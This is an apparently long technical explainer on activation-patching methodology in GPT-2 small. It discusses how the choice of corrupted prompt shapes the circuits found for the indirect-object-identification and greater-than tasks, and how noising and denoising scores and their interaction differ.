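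They illustrate the problem with a small network whose three hidden values for an input $x$ are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching $h_1$ alone does nothing because the output does not depend on it, and patching $h_2$ alone does nothing because it is always 0. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 3 along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden values become (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but only by giving $h_2$ a value it never normally takes. In GPT-2 small, removing the ineffective part of the MLP direction cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Doing the same to the residual-stream direction left most of its effect intact, at 127.5%.

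### What "position" means

The position signal cannot be a count of words from the start of the sentence. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They suspected that the heads use the distance between S1 and S2.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) later reached a more specific conclusion, that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" joining the two names. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret. Making three changes to the prompt at once while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and" preserved 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside"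 made performance worse, although the names, their order and the right answer stayed the same.

Swapping the opening names is the right contrast for position, but it does not show how the model represents position. The swap changes three things at once: the number of words before S1, the distance from S1 to S2, and whether S1 comes before or after "and". Further prompts are needed to determine which of these the model uses.

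### How well can name and position be separated?

The two formulas describe all four S-inhibition heads as a group. Mueller and colleagues then asked which parts of the heads' outputs hold each variable. They used the three corrupted prompts from the two-by-two design, with sentences built from 43 templates and 166 first names. They patched each candidate part from a corrupted prompt and compared the resulting logit difference with the one their formula predicts when only the matching variable changes. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

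| Method for choosing what to patch | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the purpose (distributed alignment search) | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| A learned selection of single dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| A learned selection of principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

For whole heads, they tried every subset of the four and settled on heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and head 8.10 for the name. The division is not sharp, since head 7.9, which belongs to the best group for position, scored 2.80 for the name on its own, slightly better than 8.10. Choosing directions or dimensions within heads worked better than choosing whole heads, as we would expect if some heads carry both variables.

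The errors look less impressive when compared with the effects being measured. An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 in the logit difference. According to the formula, reversing the name changes the logit difference by only 1.54, while reversing the position changes it by 4.01. The evidence is therefore fairly good for position and weaker for the name. Some of the error is unavoidable, because the formula predicts the same number for every sentence of a given kind, and real sentences vary. Makelov and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find their misleading MLP direction, so a low error does not prove that the model uses the directions found.

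In the benchmark's example prompts, the S2 edit changes "Nick and John … Nick" to "Nick and John … John", which moves the answer from second place to first. The double edit changes the original to "John and Nick … John", which leaves the answer in second place. Anyone reusing these prompts should go by the examples, because an appendix to the benchmark swaps the two edits' effects on position. It describes the S2 edit as reversing the name and keeping the position, and the double edit as reversing both.

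The mistake is probably only in the description. If we label Wang and colleagues' four measurements as the appendix does, the best-fitting weights are about −0.1 for position and 1.0 for the name. If we derive the labels from the prompts instead, the weights are about 2.4 and 1.0. The published weights, 2.005 and 0.768, resemble only the second pair.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2 small's residual stream into subspaces without specifying any variables. They then used prompts that change one variable at a time to see whether the patching effect fell mainly in one subspace. Their concentration score is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 when a single subspace accounts for it, and they regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. The previous word scored 0.89 in layer 4. The position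 of the repeated name scored 0.71 in layer 6 and 0.63 in layer 8, and the name's identity scored 0.50 in layer 8. Adjusting for how much each subspace varies raises the identity score to 0.79, so the lower score is not conclusive. The results suggest that the variables in the two-by-two design correspond, at least roughly, to separate parts of the model's internal state.

### Removing the repetition

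All four prompts in the two-by-two design repeat a name, so they cannot reveal a component that only registers that a repetition has occurred.

In ABC prompts such as "Alice and Bob … Charlie", no name repeats. The duplicate-token heads therefore have no earlier occurrence to attend to, the induction heads have no match, and the S-inhibition heads have no repeated name to signal. This leaves the name movers with no basis for favoring one opening name over the other. The previous-token heads' outputs also differ, because the names are new. Since every type of head should respond, the contrast suits a search for the whole circuit, but it gives little indication of which variable each head carries.

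The two contrasts also put the scores on different scales. In a run on "John and Mary … Mary", the logit difference for "Mary" over "John" should be roughly the clean value with its sign flipped. An ABC prompt contains neither name, so the difference should be near zero. Corrupting everything would therefore lower the logit difference by about 7 with the S2 contrast but only about 3.5 with the ABC contrast. A head with a drop of 1 accounts for twice as large a share of the total under the ABC contrast as under the S2 contrast.

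The label "ABC" can refer to different corruptions. Mueller and colleagues replace only the last name, which turns "Nick and John … Nick" into "Nick and John … Bob". The opening clause stays the same, so patching the previous-token heads there has no effect. It can have an effect with the prompts of Wang and colleagues, who replace all three names.

In normal IOI sentences, the repeated name also belongs to the giver, so the model could in principle use either fact to rule that name out as the recipient. Wang and colleagues separated the two by adding a middle sentence that mentions the other name again. In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Mary is still the only sensible recipient, but both names are now repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the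 time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The model clearly uses repetition, but it must also use other information, because it still got most of these passages right.

### Changing whether a name is due

The remaining variable is whether a name should come next. We can change it by replacing the last word, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink and". This keeps the names, their order and the repetition, but makes "Mary" an unlikely next word.

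The two runs are identical before the last word, so the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads score zero at the positions where the circuit uses them. Only components at the last word can have nonzero scores. The S-inhibition heads and name movers might, because their queries depend on that word, and so might components outside the IOI circuit that prepare the model to produce a name.

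ABC prompts keep the grammar of the original sentence, so a search with them would miss a component that only signals that a name is due. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found candidates for such a component in GPT-2 small. They broke the model's activations into sparse features and call some of them "Entity Indicator" features. These are active on prepositions and transitive verbs, and signal that a name or some other entity should come next. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has no type of head with this role.

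Ge and colleagues also compared "When Mary and John … John" with "When John and Mary … John", which earlier work had mostly pooled because the answer is "Mary" either way. They found subtle differences between the two feature circuits, which is unsurprising because the position signal has to differ between the sentences.

### A published list of corruptions

Heimersheim and Nanda list corrupted prompts for the IOI task, describing each edit and the property it traces. Their clean prompt is also "John and Mary … John". The last two columns here come from working out the answer to each example.

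| Example | Description of the edit, shortened | Answer and its place | What actually changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | replace names, keep the structure | Alice, second | the answer's name |
| Alice and Mary … Alice | replace names, keep the structure | Mary, second | the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | replace names, keep the structure | Bob, second | both names |
| John and Mary … Mary | change which name is the indirect object | John, first | name and position |
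| Mary and John … Mary | move the names, keep their roles | John, second | name only |
| John and Mary … Alice | break the behaviour | none | repetition, and the name at S2 |
| Alice and Mary … John | break the behaviour | none | repetition, and the name at S1 |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | change all the names | none | repetition, and all the names |

Heimersheim and Nanda misdescribe the edit in "Mary and John … Mary". In the clean prompt, John gives and Mary receives. This prompt swaps their roles but keeps the answer in second place. It therefore traces the value of the indirect object with its position fixed, as they correctly list. The prompt that fits their description of the edit is "Mary and John … John", which is missing from their list. A researcher who worked through every example would have no contrast that isolates position, the stronger of the two signals from the S-inhibition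 heads.

Prompts with one new name can change the answer or the repeated name separately. The two-by-two design can't do this because it uses only John and Mary, so changing the repeated name always changes the answer. "John and Alice … John" changes the answer but keeps the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads should carry the same signals as in the clean run, to avoid "John" and to avoid the first place, so only heads that deal with the answer should respond. "Alice and Mary … Alice" changes the repeated name but keeps the answer, so the name movers should copy "Mary" in both runs.

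"Alice and Bob … Alice" resembles the random-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used in their S-inhibition experiment. Patching the four S-inhibition heads from those sentences preserved the position signal but replaced the name signal with that of an irrelevant name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the position signal alone preserved about 69% of the difference.

No prompt can remove the repetition without also changing a name, so the best option is to compare two corrupted prompts that share a name change. "Alice and Mary … Alice" and "Alice and Mary … John" both replace the first "John" with "Alice", but only the second prompt lacks a repeated name. If a head at S2 has an effect with the second prompt but not with the first, the new name at S1 cannot be the whole explanation, and the loss of the repetition is the likely cause.

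## Which attention heads appear or vanish when the corrupted names change?

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for IOI heads with several different corruptions and found largely different heads. They denoised one head at a time, averaged over 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads. With the logit difference as the measure, they detected these:

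| Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| S2 becomes the other name ("John and Mary … Mary") | 5.5 (induction); 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition); 9.9 (name mover) | 10.7, 11.10 (negative name movers) |
| Random noise added to S2's embedding | the same five, and 3.0 (duplicate-token) | the same two |
| Both opening names become random names ("Alice and Bob … John") | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name movers) | the same two |

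Patching identifies only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer, when the corrupted prompt changes S2 (the second mention of the repeated name) to the other name. If the corrupted prompt instead replaces the opening names, patching identifies all three name movers but none of the heads that determine which name they copy.

The heads that denoising can find depend on what the corrupted run still contains. When only S2 changes, "John" and "Mary" stay in their opening positions, so a restored S-inhibition head can turn the name movers' attention back to "Mary". Restoring the S-inhibition heads together recovered the full clean logit difference (share restored: 1.04). When the opening names are new, the name movers have no "Mary" to attend to. Restored S-inhibition heads can at most direct their attention to the second position, which now holds "Bob", and this barely affects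 the logits of "Mary" and "John". A restored name mover still has an effect because its clean output already contains "Mary".

Adding noise to S2 reveals one more repetition head, but it also disturbs the model in other ways. The name movers normally give the right name an attention probability of 0.58. Under noise, they gave it 0.26 and S1 0.21, and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference. By two other measures, the noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although that head helps detect the repetition. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using ordinary sentences as corrupted prompts.

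All of these experiments used denoising. In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every head with both denoising and noising and compared the rankings under different contrasts.

### What noising measures that denoising does not

Patching one head does not change the information that the residual stream and the other heads in its layer carry past it. This information comes from the corrupted prompt in denoising and from the clean prompt in noising. The head's output switches between the same two values in both experiments, but the effect on the answer can differ because later layers combine that output with this other information.

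Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure the difference with four runs. In the earlier notation, where $f(x, v)$ is the output on prompt $x$ with the head's activation set to $v$, the interaction effect is

$$\text{interaction} = f(c, h(c)) - f(c, h(r)) - f(r, h(c)) + f(r, h(r))$$

The four terms are the results of the clean run, the noised run, the denoised run and the corrupted run. The first two make up the noising score, and the last two are the denoising score with its sign reversed, so

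$$\text{noising} = \text{denoising} + \text{interaction}$$

A positive interaction means the head matters more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and a negative one means it matters less.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising score, taken on its own, the pure indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. "Pure" means that everything bypassing the head keeps its corrupted value while the head changes. This does not make denoising a truer measure than noising, because holding those values corrupted is as much a special case as holding them clean.

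They also prove a limit on how large the interaction can be:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\Delta_{\text{head}}\| \times \|\Delta_{\text{bypass}}\| \times \text{greatest curvature}$$

The first factor is the distance between the head's clean and corrupted outputs. The second is the same distance for everything that bypasses the head. The third measures how far the later layers depart from addition over the range the four runs cover. If the later layers only added up their inputs, the head's effect would not depend on the other inputs, and the interaction would be zero.

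In the earlier toy model, $Y = 3AP$, the curvature is 3. When the contrast changes both variables, $A$ changes by 2 and $P$ by 1. The product of these three factors, 6, equals the gap between the noising and denoising scores. When the contrast changes only $A$, $P$ changes by 0 and the gap disappears.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the interaction, so two distant prompts can still produce little of it. In GPT-2 small, however, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance when Vaidvanathan and colleagues took six IOI heads with different roles and gradually moved each one's activation from its clean to its corrupted value.

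Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into a model's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of the 129 such programs in one collection. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on interactions.

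### Swapped names compared with ABC prompts

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by noising and again by denoising, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Contrast | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
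| IOI | swapped names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | start year becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | start year becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the contrast. The two directions give nearly the same ranking with swapped names but very different rankings with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, the two ABC rankings are close to unrelated. The researchers also tested models from the newer Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but the lowest values they report, 0.15 and 0.10, both come from larger versions of GPT-2.

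A rank correlation gives each of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit as much weight as each of the 26 inside it, so individual head scores are more informative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed these scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs. Each clean sentence was paired with an ABC sentence built from the same template. The table shows eight of the heads, with their ranks out of 144 in brackets.

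| Head | Type | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
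| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising, while head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. The noising score of 9.6 is negative, so the model prefers the right name more strongly when the head's output comes from an ABC prompt. A researcher who used only noising would put 9.6 among the most harmful heads in the model, although it attends to the right name and copies it.

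The published circuit has 26 heads. If we keep the top 26 heads from each method, noising includes all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while denoising includes only one, head 5.5, which ranks 19th.

With swapped names, noising places all four induction heads outside the top 26, even 5.5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. Only the corrupted names differ between the two cases, which use the same model, task and patching direction.

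This seems to conflict with the 2023 result, because Zhang and Nanda also replaced one name with the other, at S2, and their denoising scores placed head 5.5 among the five most helpful heads. The results probably differ because the swaps do. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say only that they swapped the name tokens. If they exchanged the names everywhere, "John and Mary … John" became "Mary and John … Mary". This is the name-only contrast, under which the induction heads should have little effect. Changing S2 alone also changes the position, which these heads carry. This explanation remains an inference, because the two studies also patched in different directions and used different cut-offs.

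### Why the repetition heads need a clean run around them

With ABC prompts, head 5.5 scores 1.082 under noising and 0.020 under denoising. Noising puts the head's ABC output into a run on "John and Mary … John". That output contains no location for a repeated name, so the S-inhibition heads lose part of their signal and the name movers pick out "Mary" less reliably. Denoising puts the head's clean output into a run on "Alice and Bob … Charlie", where it has almost no effect.

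Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the missing repetition, since an ABC prompt has no repeated name for the repetition heads to detect. That cannot be the whole explanation, because denoising copies in the head's clean output, which already reflects the detected repetition. The corrupted run must also lack something that later heads need in order to use that output.

The corrupted ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", the two names whose difference the experiment measures. If the restored signal does get through and shifts the name movers' attention away from the first name position, they copy "Bob" instead. The scores of the S-inhibition heads support this explanation. These heads act after the repetition heads and carry the finished signal, yet with ABC prompts their denoising scores are also small, between −0.021 and 0.254. In Zhang and Nanda's first experiment, where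 both names kept their opening positions, restoring the same heads recovered the whole answer.

A corrupted prompt such as "John and Mary … Bob" would help separate the two explanations, because it removes the repetition but keeps the opening names. If the missing names are the main obstacle, denoising the repetition heads should have a clearer effect with this prompt than with three new names. Denoising a single head would still face some obstacle, because several heads detect the repetition and the others would keep their corrupted values.

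The name movers show the opposite pattern. The clean output of 9.9 contains "Mary", so it can raise the right logit without later heads. In an ABC run, where nothing else favours "Mary" over "John", restoring this output adds 2.575. In the clean run, corrupting it subtracts only 0.294, because other heads also copy "Mary" and some later heads suppress the current answer.

### AND gates, OR gates and what they leave out

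An older account uses logic gates to explain why noising and denoising give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda call an arrangement an AND gate if it works only when every input is clean, as in their "Nobel Peace" circuit. They call it an OR gate if one clean input is enough, as with two heads that can each copy "Mary". Noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate, and denoising finds all the inputs of an OR gate.

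Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute separately and their effects add up. The three types correspond to three kinds of interaction. If a clean input counts as 1 and a corrupted one as 0, the scores for one of two inputs are:

| Gate | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
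| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used this pattern to classify the connections in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They ran automated searches in both directions and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

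The labels also fit what the heads do. AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, and OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. But the method requires the two searches to return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes additive connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these look like AND gates.

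A gate label also depends on the contrast. Chen and colleagues corrupted IOI sentences by replacing S2 with a new name, so their labels describe how the heads combine when the repetition disappears and the opening names stay. In the toy model, the components for $A$ and $P$ act much like an AND gate when both variables change. When only $A$ changes, the interaction is zero and the component for $P$ has no score, so the same method would yield a single input and no gate.

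Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how well logic gates describe the IOI circuit by using ABC prompts to noise heads in pairs and groups. If two heads form an AND gate, corrupting one breaks the gate, so the other should then matter less. This held for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. The reduction was largest for heads 8.6 and 5.5, where corrupting one lowered the other's effect by 0.503.

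The negative name movers have positive interactions, as the inputs of an AND gate do, but they don't fit that description because they lower the logit difference. Corrupting head 8.6 halves this reduction, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. The S-inhibition heads thus make the repetition heads more useful and the negative name movers more harmful, so the sign of a head's interaction is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

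The backup heads are a worse problem, because they were the standard example of an OR gate. Three of them, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, behave like name movers and have negative interactions, so on the OR reading they should matter more once the name movers are gone. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised all three name movers together, the effects of these backup heads changed by less than 0.02. Head 10.2 did take over, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its interaction is close to zero (−0.07). Head 11.2, with an interaction of 0.002, went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A head's interaction with the rest of the model therefore does not show which particular heads it can replace.

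Heads respond by degrees rather than switching fully on or off. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) moved an important component's activation in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one and measured how later components responded. If a backup component switches on only when the original fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In most cases, the response changed linearly instead. The later component was already opposing the original's effect in the clean run, and it did so less as the original signal weakened.

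They call such components counterweights. Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions given to four models released in 2024. Of the 81 later components they tested in those models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The response is linear only between the clean and corrupted values and levels off beyond them.

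Counterweights could explain why noising 9.6 appears to help the model. If later heads suppress the name that 9.6 writes, corrupting 9.6 also weakens that suppression, which can more than make up for the loss of 9.6's own contribution. An OR gate cannot produce this result, because losing one of two sufficient inputs should leave the output unchanged. Under the counterweight explanation, a corrupted prompt that changes the upstream signal more would also weaken the suppression more, so the same head can seem to have strong backup with one contrast and weak backup with another.

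### Close pairs and distant pairs

With swapped names, noising and denoising give nearly the same ranking of heads, so a researcher can report one list for both. The scores are also easier to interpret because they depend little on the state of the rest of the model.

The agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. Heads with the same activation in both prompts score zero in both directions, which helps the rankings agree. The swapped-name ranking in GPT-2 small omits all four induction heads, and running the experiment in the other direction would hardly have revealed that they were missing.

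ABC prompts reveal those heads, but their scores are harder to interpret. The noising score of 5.5 comes almost entirely from interaction with the rest of the model. It shows that the head matters when everything else runs on the clean sentence, but very little about what the head's output does alone. The scores also can't be summed. Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Whether the other 118 heads help depends on what else the researcher has patched. They contribute 1.44 towards the right name while the circuit is intact, but push the answer 1.08 towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised.

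Scores from single prompt pairs are also unreliable. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across ABC pairs was larger than its average. The averages over 1,000 pairs are precise, but averages over a few dozen could easily rank the heads differently.

With distant pairs, it is sensible to report both scores for each head, since their difference is the interaction and computing it requires no runs beyond the clean and corrupted ones. For 9.9, the scores of 2.575 and 0.294 show that the head can supply the answer almost on its own, but that losing it barely affects the clean model. Neither score shows this alone, and their average doesn't correspond to anything the model does.

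## What does the greater-than circuit explain when the start year is replaced by 01?

In the year-span task, the clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The corrupted prompt replaces 1732 with 1701, which changes one token. To continue either sentence, GPT-2 small has to determine that a year comes next, that it should be later than the start year, and what the start year is. Only the start year differs between the prompts, so the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 explains how the start year sets the cutoff between right and wrong answers, but not how the model determines that the answer should be a later year.

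### The task and the 01-prompts

The template is "The … lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with one of 120 nouns such as "siege" or "dynasty" in the gap. The century XX runs from 11 to 17 and the start year YY from 02 to 98. These limits come from GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps common years such as 1700 whole, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in ordinary tokenized text. Hanna and colleagues also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start years, 01 and 99, so that every prompt would have both right and wrong answers.

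The score, called the probability difference, is the total probability the model assigns to years above the start year minus the total it assigns to all other years. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts, and its most likely answer was always correct. A model that answered "99" every time would score 100%, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probability rises at the start year. They subtracted the probability of the year just before it from that of the year just after it, and the difference averaged 6.0%.

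Each corrupted prompt, or 01-prompt, replaces the start year's last two digits with 01, so every answer from 02 to 99 is correct for it. Suppose the original start year ends in 32. A component that raises the probability of years above 32 on the original prompt should raise the probability of years above 01 when it gets its activation from the 01-prompt. This shifts some probability onto 02 to 32, which are wrong answers to the original prompt.

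### Following the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues searched for the circuit with path patching. They used noising, which replaces activations from the clean prompts with activations from the 01-prompts. They first patched the direct connection from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits at the last position. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. With these prompts, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads quite differently.

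An MLP cannot read other positions, so attention heads must bring the start year to the last word. To find these heads, Hanna and colleagues worked backwards through the four MLPs. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both routes together when testing its inputs. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

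At the last position, these heads attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues examined what the heads write there with the logit lens, which converts each head's output directly into scores for the vocabulary. For a start year of 32, the heads raise the score of "32", which is a wrong answer. The later MLPs turn this into a preference for larger numbers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above the start year, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of them.

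MLP 8 has no such pattern in its own output. It contributes mainly by changing what later MLPs do, as the fall in the score shows when 01-activations replace each MLP's contribution along one kind of route:

| MLP | Direct route to the logits | Routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it has only a direct route.

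Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. When only the circuit's connections carried the real start year and everything else carried 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the circuit carried 01 and everything else carried the real year, the score fell to −36.6%. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) reports a score of −40.3% on its own 100 prompts when every head carried 01. The samples differ, but the similar scores suggest that the components outside the circuit can make little use of the real start year.

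It is less clear how the MLPs make the comparison. No single neuron in MLP 10 makes it alone, but the ten most important together approximate it. The heads' outputs are arranged in order of start year, which looks useful for comparing numbers. But when Hanna and colleagues removed all the year information that a linear readout could extract from those outputs, the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

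### What the two prompts share

The 01-prompt keeps the noun, the century and the rest of the sentence. It still ends in "17", so the next token should still be a two-digit year, and the words "from … to" still imply that this year is later than the start year. Patching therefore cannot detect a component that only registers that the sentence describes a span of time.

The contrast alone hides a component that makes the model predict a year, because both prompts call for one. The probability difference could detect such a component if only one of the prompts called for a year, since, unlike the logit difference, it falls whenever probability moves from correct years to words that are not years.

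Hanna and colleagues kept the task the same on purpose. For other experiments, they recommend a corrupted prompt that differs by only one or two tokens, has a different right answer and belongs to the same sort of task, so that both prompts activate the same circuit. This is a good way to trace an input through a computation, but it can't reveal what starts the computation, because the computation runs on both prompts.

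### Related prompts

Hanna and colleagues also tried other prompts, some of which call for a smaller number. For most of them, they tested how much of GPT-2's behaviour survived when they ablated everything outside the year-span circuit:

| Prompt | Appropriate answer | What GPT-2 small predicts | Share recovered by the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | above 32 | above 32 | 98.8% |
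| a luxury good's price range, from 1732 dollars to 17… | above 32 | above 32 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | above 32 | above 32 | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | below 32 | above 32 | over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | below 32 | above 32 | over 90% |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | above 32 | 32 | not tested; other components do the work |

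The first two results suggest that the circuit is not specific to the word "lasted", or even to dates. For the number series, adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 to the original circuit raised the recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%.

The last three prompts show that the 01-contrast doesn't explain when GPT-2 uses the greater-than circuit. GPT-2 uses it on prompts where a war "ended in 1732 and started in 17", but it gives the wrong answer there. Patching 01-activations into the circuit improves performance on these prompts because it weakens the push towards later years. The circuit would help with "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model relies on entirely different heads and MLPs and repeats 32. Something in the wording must therefore affect whether the circuit produces the answer, and it doesn't differ between the clean prompt and the 01-prompt in any pair.

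The 01-results fit two explanations equally well. Phrases such as "from … to" may activate the circuit in GPT-2, or the circuit may be active by default whenever the text contains numbers like these, unless the context suppresses it. Hanna and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they gave the model random sequences of four-digit numbers from one century. After a short sequence, the model mostly predicted a number higher than the last one, and the same circuit was responsible. This tendency weakened as the sequence grew, and by 20 numbers the model predicted lower numbers about half the time.

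Reversing the wording from "started … ended" to "ended … started" doesn't provide the missing contrast. The correct answer changes from a later year to an earlier one, but GPT-2 small predicts later years for both wordings, so there is no change in behaviour to trace.

More recent work makes the transfer results look less general. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identified the important connections separately for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different wordings of the greater-than task. This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 results, because Hanna and colleagues tested whether one circuit was enough to reproduce the behaviour on another prompt, while Wu and colleagues compared which connections mattered most. A circuit can be enough to reproduce the behaviour even if the model normally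 relies on somewhat different connections.

The circuit may not carry over to other models either. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters, which all answered about 99.6% of greater-than prompts correctly. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads whose attention best matched the task, replacing their activations with averages over greater-than prompts. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but by only 5 in OLMoE 1B-7B and 1 in OLMo 1B. Because Xu's averages keep the sentence frame fixed, much as the 01-contrast does, the models seem to differ even in how they handle the start year.

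### An uneven contrast

Replacing 98 with 01 changes the right answers far more than replacing 02 with 01. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model spreads its probability evenly over all the right answers. On a clean prompt, it scores +1. On an 01-prompt, it spreads its probability over the 98 years from 02 to 99. Of these, $99 - YY$ are right for the original start year and $YY - 1$ are wrong, so the corrupted score is

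$$\frac{(99 - YY) - (YY - 1)}{98} = \frac{100 - 2YY}{98}$$

and the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is

$$1 - \frac{100 - 2YY}{98} = \frac{YY - 1}{49}$$

| Start year | Clean score | Corrupted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 74 | 1 | −0.49 | 1.49 |
| 98 | 1 | −0.98 | 1.98 |

The gap is 97 times as large for a start year of 98 as for 02. In a dataset with equal numbers of every start year, the 24 latest start years account for 43% of the total gap and the 24 earliest for 6%. An average patching score therefore mostly reflects how the model handles late start years. A component that is essential only for early start years could still receive a low average score.

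Replacing the start year with 01 could affect the ranking of components in GPT-2 small, because some depend on the start year. The third most important neuron in MLP 10 contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but has a distinct effect outside that range. A contrast that gave every start year equal weight might rank such neurons differently.

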